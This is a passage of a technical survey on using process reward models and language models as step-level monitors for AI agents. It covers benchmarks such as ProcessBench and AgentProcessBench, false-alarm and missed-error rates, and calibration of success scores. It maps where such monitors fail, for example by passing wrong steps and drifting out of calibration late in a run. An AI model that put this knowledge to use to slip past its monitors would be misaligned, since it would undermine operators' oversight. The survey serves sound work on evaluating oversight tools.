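One PRM, trained on the human labels of PRM800K, found the first error in 35.7 per cent of the flawed solutions to OlympiadBench problems and passed 87.3 per cent of the flawless ones. Its F1, the harmonic mean of those two rates, was 50.7. A verifier that flags every solution or none has an F1 of zero.

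Computing F1 requires yes-or-no verdicts, and two of the PRMs, from the developer Skywork, gave continuous scores. For each of them, Zheng and colleagues chose the cut-off with the highest F1 on GSM8K, the benchmark's grade-school problems, and applied it to all four sets of problems. The larger Skywork model shows how badly a cut-off chosen on easy problems can do on hard ones:

| Problems | Average steps in a flawless solution | Flawed solutions with the first error found | Flawless solutions flagged |
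|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 5.1 | 61.8% | 17.1% |
| MATH (competition) | 6.0 | 43.8% | 30.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 8.7 | 17.9% | 68.1% |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiad level) | 7.4 | 14.0% | 58.1% |

Longer solutions give a verifier more chances to raise a false alarm, but that explains only part of the increase. If the model's false-alarm rate per step had been the same on OlympiadBench as on GSM8K, it would have flagged about 27 per cent of the flawless OlympiadBench solutions instead of 68. Choosing a new cut-off on OlympiadBench itself raised F1 only from 22.9 to 27.1, and the model still flagged 52 per cent of the flawless solutions.

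Later work has chosen cut-offs in several ways. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) chooses both the cut-off and the method of computing step scores separately for each model, again by the highest F1 on GSM8K, so its GSM8K results come from the same data used to make those choices. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses 0.5 for its own model. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of scientific and logical reasoning, sets aside 20 flawless and 20 flawed solutions per subject to choose the cut-off. This avoids tuning on the test data, but 20 flawless solutions are too few to measure the false-alarm rate well. If the true rate is 10 per cent, the estimate has a standard error of almost 7 percentage points.

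*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) uses one cut-off per model to detect errors in reasoning about images. The cut-off is chosen for the highest overall F1, and neutral steps are left out of the calculation. A live alarm must either fire or not fire at every step, including neutral ones such as a fruitless search.

All these thresholds except the fixed 0.5 maximize F1, which gives equal weight to finding errors and passing flawless work. An operator might care far more about one than the other. F1 also counts an alarm one step late as a complete miss, even though it may still prevent some of the damage.

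PRM scores on ProcessBench have risen since 2024, when the best PRM in the original comparison averaged 56.5 and o1-mini, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI, averaged 87.9. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports 75.8 for a 14-billion-parameter PRM, only 1.5 points above an existing 7-billion-parameter PRM in the same comparison. o1-mini's 2024 score is still the highest. The *GPRM* comparison omits Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had the best overall ProcessBench score in the comparison by *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, so 75.8 may not be the best score for a PRM.

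GPRM isn't ready for live monitoring either, because it judges each step using the steps that come after it. Without those later steps, it picked the wrong step in 37.6 per cent of cases. With them, the figure fell to 15.7 per cent, largely because it no longer mistook detours for errors. In a test on failed agent runs, GPRM found the earliest error in 54 per cent of them, compared with 28 per cent for GPT-4.1, an older general-purpose model, with a simple prompt. A live monitor would have to simulate the rest of the run before scoring a step, which for an agent could mean sending emails or changing bookings.

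### Human labels for 8,509 agent steps

*AgentProcessBench* applies this kind of test to tool use. It uses 50 tasks from each of four benchmarks: HotpotQA (questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles), GAIA, BFCL (calling software functions over several turns) and τ²-Bench. Five agents, from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to GPT-5, attempted each task, producing 1,000 trajectories with 8,509 steps to label.

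The labels are +1, 0 and −1, as in the flight change. Once a step gets −1, every later step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to an unrelated part of the task. If the agent cancels the wrong booking and then tells the customer that everything is fine, both steps get −1. If it then looks up the baggage rules for another passenger, that step could still get +1.

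Two experts labelled each trajectory independently, agreeing on 89.1 per cent of the steps (Cohen's kappa 0.767), and then settled their differences by discussion. They could see suggested labels from three language models, which might have swayed them, but their final labels matched each model's only 67 to 72 per cent of the time. A separate group relabelled 100 trajectories without the suggestions and agreed with the original labels on 84 per cent of the steps. Since human annotators disagreed on more than one step in ten, no verifier could be expected to match the labels perfectly.

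The researchers then asked 20 language models to label the same trajectories. *Step accuracy* is the share of all steps where the model's label matches the human label. *First-error accuracy* is the share of trajectories where the model and the human annotators gave their first −1 at the same step, or where neither gave one.

| Model | Step accuracy (%) | First-error accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview-Thinking | 81.6 | 65.8 |
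| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 78.3 | 55.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5-Thinking | 75.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 74.8 | 61.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 72.8 | 59.6 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 71.4 | 56.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.4 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.2-Thinking | 71.0 | 57.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.1 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 68.5 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | 65.0 | 43.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 63.2 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 60.0 | 44.4 |
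| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 58.9 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.8 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.1 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.9 | 38.9 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct | 54.4 | 42.1 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.3 | 40.2 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | 35.3 | 37.5 |

These figures look less impressive next to a rule that labels every step +1. According to the benchmark's statistics, a little over 60 per cent of the steps are +1, so the rule would reach that step accuracy without catching any errors. Eight of the 20 models did worse. On BFCL, the rule would score about 77 per cent, close to the best model's 81.8 per cent.

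All 20 models are general-purpose models following a prompt, not trained PRMs. None is newer than early 2026, so current models may well do better. A live monitor may do worse, however, because each model saw the whole trajectory before labelling any of it. The prompt told the models to avoid hindsight, but a live monitor wouldn't have the later steps at all. On the longest quarter of the trajectories, first-error accuracy fell by 11 to 22 points and step accuracy by 4 to 13.

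First-error accuracy is the more useful of the two measures for an alarm. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake at step 5 of a 12-step run and every later step depends on it. A verifier that labels step 5 as +1 and steps 6 to 12 as −1 gets 11 of 12 steps right, or 92 per cent, but misses the one call the operator wanted to stop.

### Which steps the models confuse

The researchers published a full breakdown of which labels two models, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, confused with each other. Both gave +1 too often, the Qwen model more so. Neutral steps were the hardest to label, and the models often labelled them +1. The researchers' explanation is that the value of an exploratory step often becomes clear only later, for example when the agent uses a document it found.

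These mistakes affect an alarm differently. Labelling a neutral search +1 does no harm, since neither label should interrupt the agent. Labelling it −1 causes a false alarm, and labelling a wrong cancellation +1 lets the cancellation through. A bias towards +1 therefore mostly reduces the alarm's power to detect wrong steps. The models sometimes erred in the other direction, inventing constraints that the task didn't contain and marking correct steps as wrong.

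Language models don't seem to err in the same direction on every task. On scientific and logical reasoning, Sun and colleagues found that prompted language models tended to flag too many errors, while trained PRMs tended to overlook errors. An operator can't assume that a particular verifier is lenient without checking it on the task at hand.

The location of the first mistake also varied by task. In HotpotQA and GAIA, the agent often made it at the first step, for example with a badly formatted tool call or an unworkable search strategy. In τ²-Bench, it tended to come later, often when the agent broke a policy or misunderstood a new request from the customer. A monitor for customer service therefore has to stay reliable late in a conversation and check each step against the policies as well as the task.

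### Why weak agents can have a high share of correct steps

The smallest of the five agents, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, completed the fewest tasks, yet a relatively high share of its steps were correct. It tended to give up early on difficult tasks. Steps that depend on a mistake also count as mistakes (−1), so giving up early keeps the number of −1 labels low.

Suppose two agents both take three good steps and then make the same mistake. One stops there, with three correct steps out of four, or 75 per cent. The other takes eight more steps that build on the mistake, and ends with three out of twelve, or 25 per cent. The share of correct steps mostly measures how long each agent kept going after the mistake, so an average step score shouldn't be used to compare agents that stop at different times.

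### Choosing among finished runs

The step labels also helped in choosing among finished runs. Agents attempted each GAIA question eight times, and five of the language models acted as judges. Taking the first run that the judge considered successful gave a correct answer 36 to 57 per cent of the time, depending on the judge. Using the judge's step labels to choose among the runs it considered successful improved the results for all five judges, raising the range to 43 to 64 per cent. A majority vote was correct 49.1 per cent of the time, and a perfect judge would have reached 77.4 per cent.

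The best judge, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, improved from 56.6 to 64.2 per cent. When the researchers dropped the rule about dependent steps and had it judge each step separately, its score fell to 50.9, so keeping track of the consequences of a mistake seems to matter. But all the percentages are multiples of 1/53, which suggests the test had only 53 questions. Gemini-3-Flash-Preview's improvement, from 56.6 to 58.5, would then be a single question.

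The labels can also serve as training data. Training a model on 800 of the trajectories raised its step accuracy on the other 200 from 55.3 to 74.6 per cent. Each task has five trajectories, though, so some tasks may have appeared in both groups.

### Judging a call before it runs

*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers on tool calls that hadn't run yet. Each of its 984 test cases contains the history so far, a correct next call and a plausible wrong one, and the verifier has to pick the correct call. Some wrong calls come from a model that was following a known good run and departed from it at one step. Others come from complete failed runs, where a language model located the first mistake and proposed a correction. Three language models vetted the pairs, and a human check of 100 pairs agreed with the models' result 96 per cent of the time.

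Guessing would give 50 per cent. The table shows some of the results, in per cent, for the four benchmarks that supplied the cases:

| Verifier | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 91.5 | 93.0 | 45.9 | 70.0 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5 | 87.3 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 83.7 | 74.4 |
| ToolPRM-GRPO (trained for tool use) | 84.7 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 70.0 | 78.6 |
| Math-Shepherd (trained on mathematics) | 59.3 | 33.6 | 53.0 | 57.7 | 50.9 |
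| Web-Shepherd (trained on web navigation) | 52.0 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 43.4 | 49.2 |

The PRMs for mathematics and web navigation were barely distinguishable from guessing. ToolPRM-GRPO, a 4-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues trained, had the best average, but its training data came from BFCL and ToolSandbox. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku both did better on the two benchmarks it wasn't trained on. Its lead came entirely from BFCL, where the general-purpose models did worse than guessing. That is odd, and a reason to be careful with the BFCL results, because GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku were two of the three models that vetted the pairs.

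In one BFCL case, the user asks the agent to copy some files into a backup folder. The wrong call copies them by their full paths, which matches the request, but this copy tool only works inside the current folder. The correct call changes folder first. A verifier can catch the error before the call runs only if it checks the call against the tool's description.

Li and colleagues also used some of the verifiers to choose among eight candidates. Verifiers that scored below 50 per cent on the benchmark often made the agent perform worse than using no verifier. Even a perfect score wouldn't provide a threshold for intervention, because the benchmark only compares one call with another.

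### Running code to check the result

A verifier that waits for the result can still miss an error if it only reads the text. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) studied agents that analyse data by writing and running code. In one example, the agent was supposed to draw a 5.5-kilometre risk zone on a map of deforestation. The code ran, the agent reported that it had saved the map, and the PRM marked the step as correct, but the map didn't show the zone. Qiu and colleagues call this a *silent error* because nothing in the output indicates it.

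The existing PRMs also made the opposite mistake of penalizing exploration. An agent that hasn't seen a data file may guess a column name, get an error message, look at the file and carry on correctly. The PRMs gave such steps low scores even in runs that ended with the right answer, so a low threshold on these scores could stop an agent for learning how its data is laid out.

Qiu and colleagues built a verifier, DataPRM, to deal with both problems. It receives the history, the latest step and its result, and then investigates:

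1. It writes code of its own to inspect the agent's files and intermediate results, and can call on other models to read images or long documents.
2. It reads the output and, if necessary, runs further checks.
3. It gives the step a score with a short explanation, which it can consult when it judges later steps.

The score is 1 for a correct step, 0.5 for an error that the agent can learn from and correct, and 0 for an error that it can't recover from. An alarm on these scores has only two useful settings. A threshold of 0.5 or lower stops the agent only for irrecoverable errors, and a higher one also stops it for correctable errors, such as guessing a wrong column name. The labels came mainly from a language model, and 86 per cent of the labels were right in a manual check of 100 steps.

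Qiu and colleagues tested DataPRM, which has 4 billion parameters, by having it choose among up to 16 runs by a much larger agent on DABStep, a benchmark of data-analysis questions. Its choices were correct 40.9 per cent of the time, compared with 38.0 per cent for a majority vote, 34.2 for the best of the existing PRMs and 29.1 for a mathematics PRM with 72 billion parameters. The mathematics PRM did worse with 16 runs than with 8, probably because more runs gave it more chances to score a wrong one highest. On 78 tasks from ScienceAgentBench, another data-analysis benchmark, DataPRM was correct 25.6 per cent of the time and a majority vote 23.1, a difference of two tasks. Qiu and colleagues also trained an agent with DataPRM's scores as rewards, and it did better on two other benchmarks than one trained only on final results.

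Interacting with the environment brought only a modest measured benefit, although the paper describes it as critical. When choosing among 16 runs, a version of the verifier that only reasoned about the text was correct 38.9 per cent of the time. Letting it run code in the agent's environment raised this to 39.8 per cent, and adding the three-level score raised it to 40.9 per cent. This test may understate the value for a live monitor, because a finished run with a silent error could lose to a better run for other reasons, whereas a monitor has only one run to watch.

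Checking also takes time. DataPRM took 24.7 seconds per sample and used about 21,000 tokens, three times as many as GenPRM, an existing PRM that only reads. Running many checks in parallel cut the average to 3.3 seconds, but that probably helps less when an agent is waiting for a single verdict.

DataPRM's developers released it for scoring complete runs, and it normally rebuilds the agent's workspace by rerunning all the earlier code. *AdaPRA* (2026) reports that using DataPRM during a run required five changes. The agents in that study sometimes spent hours training models in a single attempt, so rerunning the code wasn't feasible, and DataPRM had to work in a separate folder linked to the agent's live files.

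### From step accuracy to false alarms

Suppose a verifier checks 100 successful ten-step runs and wrongly flags 50 of the 1,000 steps, for a step accuracy of 95 per cent. The false alarm rate per run is 5 per cent if all 50 mistakes fall in the same five runs, but 50 per cent if each falls in a different run. Step accuracy is the same in both cases, so an operator can't use it to work out how many good runs the alarm would interrupt.

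First-error accuracy partly accounts for false alarms, because a run without errors counts as correct only if the verifier flags none of its steps. But it combines those runs with runs that contain a mistake. If half the runs contained no errors, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview-Thinking's 65.8 per cent could mean that it passed 95 per cent of the good runs and located 37 per cent of the mistakes, or that it passed 60 per cent and located 72 per cent. In the first case it would rarely interrupt a good run but would fail to locate most mistakes, while in the second it would interrupt four good runs in ten. ProcessBench reports the two accuracies separately, which revealed the Skywork model's false alarms.

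A run can also succeed despite a faulty step. On Omni-MATH, the experts found errors in 51.8 per cent of the solutions with a correct final answer. A perfect verifier would flag all of them, and its false alarm rate, which counts flags on successful runs, would be 51.8 per cent. In successful agent runs on τ²-Bench, about 8 per cent of the steps were labelled −1, or roughly one per run. An airline that only wants to stop runs that are going to fail would count an alarm at such a step as false. But if the step was an unauthorized refund, the airline would want the alarm however the run ended.

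## Whether a score of 0.7 means a 70 per cent chance of success

A verifier can find most faulty steps and still give scores that are wrong as probabilities. It is *calibrated* if prefixes with a score of 0.7 go on to succeed 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other score. With a calibrated verifier, an operator who wanted to interrupt runs with less than a 40 per cent chance of success could set the threshold at 0.4. On mathematical solutions, popular PRMs often give scores far above the actual chance of success. There are hardly any measurements of calibration for agents that use tools.

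### The same prefix is worth more to a stronger model

The *success probability* of a prefix is the chance that a given policy, continuing from that prefix, ends with a correct result. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, write it as

q_t = P^π(Y = 1 | H_t)

where H_t is the history up to step t, Y is 1 if the run succeeds, and π is the policy. The success probability also depends on the tools and the step limit, since a run that would succeed in 50 steps fails if the limit is 20.

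Suppose a strong model has a 0.9 probability of correctly completing a half-finished solution, and a weak model has a 0.3 probability. The PRM's input usually contains only the problem and the steps so far, so both models get the same score. A score of 0.6 would be 0.3 too low for the strong model and 0.3 too high for the weak one. If the threshold for intervention were 0.5, the weak model would continue without intervention, although it would probably fail.

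Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) give an extreme example in *Know What You Don't Know*. They used a PRM to score 500 competition problems before any solution had begun, and calculated from the scores how many solutions each of six models should attempt. The average was 1.04 per problem for every model, although the models' success rates ranged from 23 to 80 per cent. Under the rule they used, one attempt is enough only if the score is at least 0.99, so at least 96 per cent of the problems must have scored that high. High scores are understandable from a PRM trained to recognize faulty steps, because an empty solution contains none, but they don't predict whether a model will solve the problem.

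*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) defines the probability of success for a particular policy. An agent estimates the probability that an agent built on the same underlying model will succeed, sometimes after seeing part of the run. The estimate may still be wrong, but it can be compared with that second agent's success rate.

The true probability of success can rise or fall during a run, but its average over all runs stays the same from step to step, if finished runs count as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Operators can therefore check a verifier by comparing its average score at any step with the agent's success rate. If an agent completes 56 per cent of its tasks, calibrated scores average 0.56 after step 1 and after step 5. Scores that average 0.8 after step 1 are too high.

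### Measuring calibration

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the score r and the outcome y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (r_i − y_i)²

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts the scores into bins, such as 0.6 to 0.7, and compares the average score in each bin with the share of successes there:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |average score in bin b − share of successes in bin b|

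Lower is better for both. In an invented example, three verifiers each score one prefix from each of ten runs. Three of the first five runs succeed, and one of the last five does.

| Verifier | Score for runs 1–5 | Score for runs 6–10 | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Runs below 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.71 | None |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 6–10 |
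| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | All |

Verifier A's scores are 0.3 too high in both groups, and Verifier B gives the same scores with that error removed. Verifier C gives every run the overall success rate of 0.4. Its ECE is perfect, but its scores don't show which runs are in trouble. Park and colleagues call this *predictor collapse*. The Brier score distinguishes C from B, although B's Brier score isn't zero either, because a single run's outcome is counted as 0 or 1 and a forecast of 0.6 never matches it.

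Brier scores are hard to compare between sets of tasks because they depend on how often runs succeed. A verifier that always predicts the average success rate gets a Brier score of 0.25 if half the runs succeed and 0.09 if a tenth do, even though it is no better in the second case.

A and B rank the runs identically, but with a threshold of 0.45, B raises an alarm in five runs and A in none. In *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey found the same thing with real agents on τ²-Bench. They recalibrated the scores with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from scores to probabilities. The AUROC, which depends only on how the scores are ranked, changed by 0.3 standard errors, while a measure that grades the probability at every step changed by 43 standard errors.

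Raising the threshold to 0.7 would also correct for verifier A's error, because its scores are wrong by the same amount everywhere. But if a score of 0.9 means a success probability of 0.8 on easy tasks and 0.1 on hard ones, no single threshold suits both. Even perfect calibration doesn't limit how many good runs trigger an alarm, because the monitor checks the score at every step.

### How far PRMs overestimate

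Park and colleagues tested three PRMs: Qwen-PRM (Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B), Shepherd-PRM (from *Math-Shepherd*) and ReasonEval. Six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters wrote the solutions to 500 competition problems from MATH500 and 60 much harder ones from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

They took 500 problems from the MATH training set, had each model write eight solutions per problem, and ran eight rollouts from every prefix to estimate the true success probabilities for calibration. At around 20 steps per solution, that is about 640,000 rollouts for each model. They could then compare the share of successful rollouts with the PRM's score.

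Both Qwen-PRM and Shepherd-PRM overestimated the chance of success far more than they underestimated it, especially with weaker models and harder problems. Some prefixes scored near 1 even though almost no rollout from them succeeded.

The training labels may partly explain why scores overstate the chance of success. *Math-Shepherd*'s hard labels lead to scores well above it. Qwen-PRM's labels mark whether the steps are correct, but a weak model can write several correct steps and still be unlikely to finish the solution.

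### Why rescaling the scores fell short

The simplest way to calibrate a PRM is to leave the model alone and adjust its output. *Temperature scaling* divides the PRM's raw outputs for "good" and "bad", ℓ_good and ℓ_bad, by a constant T before turning them into a probability:

r = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ℓ_good − ℓ_bad) / T))

Temperature scaling divides the logit of each score by a constant T, which developers choose using labelled data. With T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75. But however large T is, a score above 0.5 never drops below 0.5, so temperature scaling can't correct a score of 0.9 for a prefix with a success probability of 0.05.

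*Isotonic regression* fits a curve from scores to success rates that never falls but can otherwise have any shape. *Histogram binning* replaces each score with the observed success rate in its bin. Both can turn 0.9 into 0.05, but they must correct every PRM score of 0.9 in the same way. If a score of 0.9 corresponds to a success rate of 0.8 on the problems used for fitting, it becomes 0.8 on AIME problems too.

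In Park and colleagues' tests, these methods often helped with weak models, whose solutions scored too high almost everywhere. They did poorly on AIME.

Park and colleagues instead retrained a small part of the PRM, so that the correction could depend on the type of problem and the position of the step. They used *quantile regression*, which predicts several points of a distribution instead of a single value. Their PRM predicts the 10, 50 and 90 per cent quantiles of the success probability. If the 10 per cent quantile is 0.3, the success probability should be below 0.3 for only a tenth of similar prefixes.

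For a quantile β, a prediction r and an observed share of successful rollouts p̃, the training penalty is

β × max(0, p̃ − r) + (1 − β) × max(0, r − p̃)

With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.18 for overestimating by 0.2 and 0.02 for underestimating by the same amount. This pushes the prediction down until only about a tenth of the true values lie below it. With β = 0.5, the penalties are equal, so the prediction is the median.

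An alarm could use the extra numbers. A cautious operator could interrupt a run as soon as the 10 per cent quantile fell below the threshold, while one who wanted few interruptions could wait until the median or the 90 per cent quantile did. Park and colleagues mention monitoring and backtracking as possible uses but didn't test an alarm.

### Errors before and after calibration

The table shows the results for Qwen-PRM, using the median prediction after calibration. Here the Brier score compares the prediction with the share of successful rollouts rather than with a single outcome.

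| Model writing the solution | MATH500, ECE | MATH500, Brier | AIME, ECE | AIME, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 → 0.094 | 0.241 → 0.069 | 0.236 → 0.004 | 0.194 → 0.003 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 → 0.152 | 0.205 → 0.121 | 0.284 → 0.078 | 0.227 → 0.041 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.155 → 0.141 | 0.154 → 0.127 | 0.401 → 0.087 | 0.330 → 0.073 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 → 0.086 | 0.101 → 0.082 | 0.355 → 0.098 | 0.289 → 0.072 |
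| R1-Llama-8B | 0.131 → 0.091 | 0.161 → 0.089 | 0.476 → 0.076 | 0.385 → 0.078 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 → 0.086 | 0.148 → 0.083 | 0.508 → 0.069 | 0.414 → 0.069 |

Before calibration, the scores for R1-Qwen-7B's solutions to AIME problems were off by 51 percentage points on average. Calibration reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) on AIME by more than 70 per cent for all six models. The improvement on MATH500 was sometimes small, and a variant of ECE that weights all bins equally rose slightly for two models, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent.

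The AIME figures are less impressive than they look, because a PRM can get a low ECE there without distinguishing good solutions from bad ones, a problem called predictor collapse. Llama-3.2-1B solves 0.4 per cent of the problems, so a PRM that always gave a score of zero would have an ECE of about 0.004, the same as the calibrated PRM. The other models solve between 3 and 14 per cent, and always predicting each model's average would give a low ECE for them too. The table therefore shows that the calibrated PRM no longer gives hopeless solutions high scores, but not how well it identifies the few that will succeed.

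### What an overestimate costs

Park and colleagues used the calibrated scores to decide how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N. To have at least one success with probability C, the number of attempts must be at least

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

If each independent attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success, nine attempts are needed for at least a 95 per cent chance that one or more succeed. If the PRM's score is 0.6 and the system treats it as the probability of success, it makes only four attempts. The real chance that at least one succeeds is then 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent. Even if one does succeed, something has to recognize the correct solution among the four.

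In the experiment, C was 0.99 and the maximum was 64 attempts per problem. Llama-3.2-1B solved 22.6 per cent of the MATH500 problems with one attempt and 47.6 per cent when Qwen-PRM picked the best of 64. When the uncalibrated scores set the number of attempts, the model made about one per problem and solved 22.8 per cent. When the 10 per cent quantile of the calibrated PRM set the number, it made about 41 and solved 46.2 per cent. On AIME, the calibrated PRM saved less than 10 per cent of the maximum number of attempts for every model.

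The number of attempts now also depended on the model. On MATH500 it ranged from 15 for Qwen-2.5-7B to 41 for Llama-3.2-1B, even though the calculation's only input was the problem. The calibration must therefore be different for each model, so an operator who replaces the agent's model would have to check it again.

### A follow-up with much larger errors

In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) tried to improve on quantile regression. A model that predicts each quantile separately can put the 90 per cent quantile below the 80 per cent one. Their method avoids this by using optimal transport, a way of mapping one distribution onto another, to learn a single curve that never falls as the quantile rises. An operator can read any quantile off the curve without retraining.

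For Qwen-PRM, optimal transport usually did better than both the original scores and the same study's version of quantile regression, but the remaining errors on AIME were large. With R1-Qwen-7B, the expected calibration error was 0.770 before calibration, 0.433 after quantile regression and 0.423 after optimal transport. Park and colleagues reported 0.508 before calibration and 0.069 after it for the same PRM and model.

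The paper doesn't explain the gap. Ma and colleagues trained only a new output layer for quantile regression, while Park and colleagues also adjusted some of the PRM's internal layers. That could explain a difference after calibration, but not before it. The papers also differ in their number of AIME problems (60 and 90), but the uncalibrated errors on MATH500 are also higher in the later paper.

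Calibration increased Shepherd-PRM's ECE on AIME. Averaged over the six models, the ECE rose by 56 per cent with quantile regression and by 48 per cent with optimal transport. For R1-Qwen-7B, it rose from 0.220 to 0.444 with quantile regression and to 0.550 with optimal transport. Park and colleagues had found that their own method worked well for Shepherd-PRM, although they show those results only in graphs.

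An error of 0.07 might be tolerable for an alarm, but an error of 0.4 would make a threshold of 0.5 almost meaningless. Because the two papers disagree this much about the same PRM, operators should measure the error on their own tasks rather than assume that a published calibration method has removed it.

### How confident agents are in their own work

Two studies from January 2026 measure the calibration of agents' confidence in their own work, not of PRM scores. Whatever led an agent to make a mistake may also make it confident in the result, while a separate verifier can at least make different mistakes.

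Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared agents that search for information with agents that run code. They tested three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one without tools, one with tools through prompting alone, and one with tools after reinforcement learning. The table shows the average confidence on questions that all three versions got wrong.

| Questions | Tool | No tool | Tool, prompting only | Tool, after reinforcement learning |
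|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues say this is because faulty code often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, even if it doesn't answer the question. But even with code, the model's average confidence in its wrong answers was close to 0.9. This average leaves out correct answers, so a model that became less confident about everything would score better on it.

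They then trained search agents with rewards for both correct answers and accurate confidence. One reward was

1[correct] − (q − 1[correct])²

where q is the stated confidence and 1[correct] is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, which is as much as a correct answer with zero confidence. On Natural Questions, the 3-billion-parameter agent's ECE fell from 0.528 to 0.091, but its accuracy fell from 43.1 to 22.3 per cent. The agent had become much better calibrated and much less useful.

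A second reward, which was always higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one, kept accuracy at 45.5 per cent but reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) only to 0.303. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE only to 0.500, though Xuan and colleagues fixed the temperature at 1.5 instead of fitting it. The largest model they tested had 7 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to current leading agents.

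Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, estimated confidence from the whole run instead of asking the agent for it. They calculated 48 features from the probabilities that the model gave to its own words, such as how much these varied within a step and how they changed between steps. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, then turned the features into a probability of success. Its reduced version, which drops the less useful features, did best:

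| Method | SimpleQA, ECE | GPQA, ECE | HLE, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's stated confidence | 0.121 | 0.454 | 0.656 |
| Word probabilities in the last step, with temperature scaling | 0.071 | 0.139 | 0.436 |
| Features of the whole run, reduced version | 0.068 | 0.102 | 0.031 |

On SimpleQA, which has short factual questions, the new method was barely better than temperature scaling. On HLE (Humanity's Last Exam), which has very hard questions from many fields, it was far better, probably because the agent rarely succeeds there and temperature scaling can't lower a confidence of 0.9 below 0.5. The method's probabilities on HLE were about right on average, but its AUROC was only 0.644, so it was still not very good at separating runs that would succeed from runs that would fail.

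The method needs access to the word probabilities, which not every provider offers. Zhang and colleagues tested it on finished runs. They argue that the same features could work on partial runs, but some of those features, such as the total number of steps, aren't available to a live monitor.

### Calibration at different points in a run

A score can be calibrated across all steps but miscalibrated at particular steps. Suppose that prefixes with a score of 0.7 succeed 80 per cent of the time at step 2 and 60 per cent of the time at step 20. If there are equally many of each, the average is 70 per cent and these prefixes add nothing to the ECE. But the verifier is overconfident late in the run, when a mistaken payment or cancellation may be more likely.

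Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, found this pattern in real runs of up to 50 steps by four models. Pooling all the checkpoints hid the overconfidence at the later ones. The agents' stated confidence also didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. An operator should therefore check whether a verifier beats that baseline before relying on its scores.

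Lin and colleagues also point out that calibrated step scores don't by themselves give a calibrated forecast for the whole run. Suppose each of ten steps is correct with probability 0.9 and the verifier gives each a score of 0.9, so the step scores are perfectly calibrated. The share of runs in which all ten steps are correct still depends on how the errors are distributed. It is 35 per cent if the errors are independent and 90 per cent if they always occur together, and it could be as low as zero if no run contains more than one error.

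An operator can measure calibration without rollouts by recording the score at a given step in many runs and comparing it with how the runs ended. With 100 runs that scored about 0.7 at step 5, the observed success rate has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 70 per cent from 55 but not from 65. Counting several steps from each run adds little precision, because they share the same outcome.

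The comparison also has to include runs that hit the step limit. In Raghu and colleagues' data from WebShop, a simulated online shop, leaving out unfinished runs removed 47 per cent of the sample, and those runs were about three times as long as the rest. A live alarm also leaves gaps in the data, because the runs it stops have no outcome. Statistical corrections for unfinished runs generally assume that the stopping was unrelated to how the run was going, but an alarm stops runs because they seem to be going badly. To keep checking the calibration, an operator would have to let some flagged runs continue, preferably in a copy of the environment where they can do no harm.

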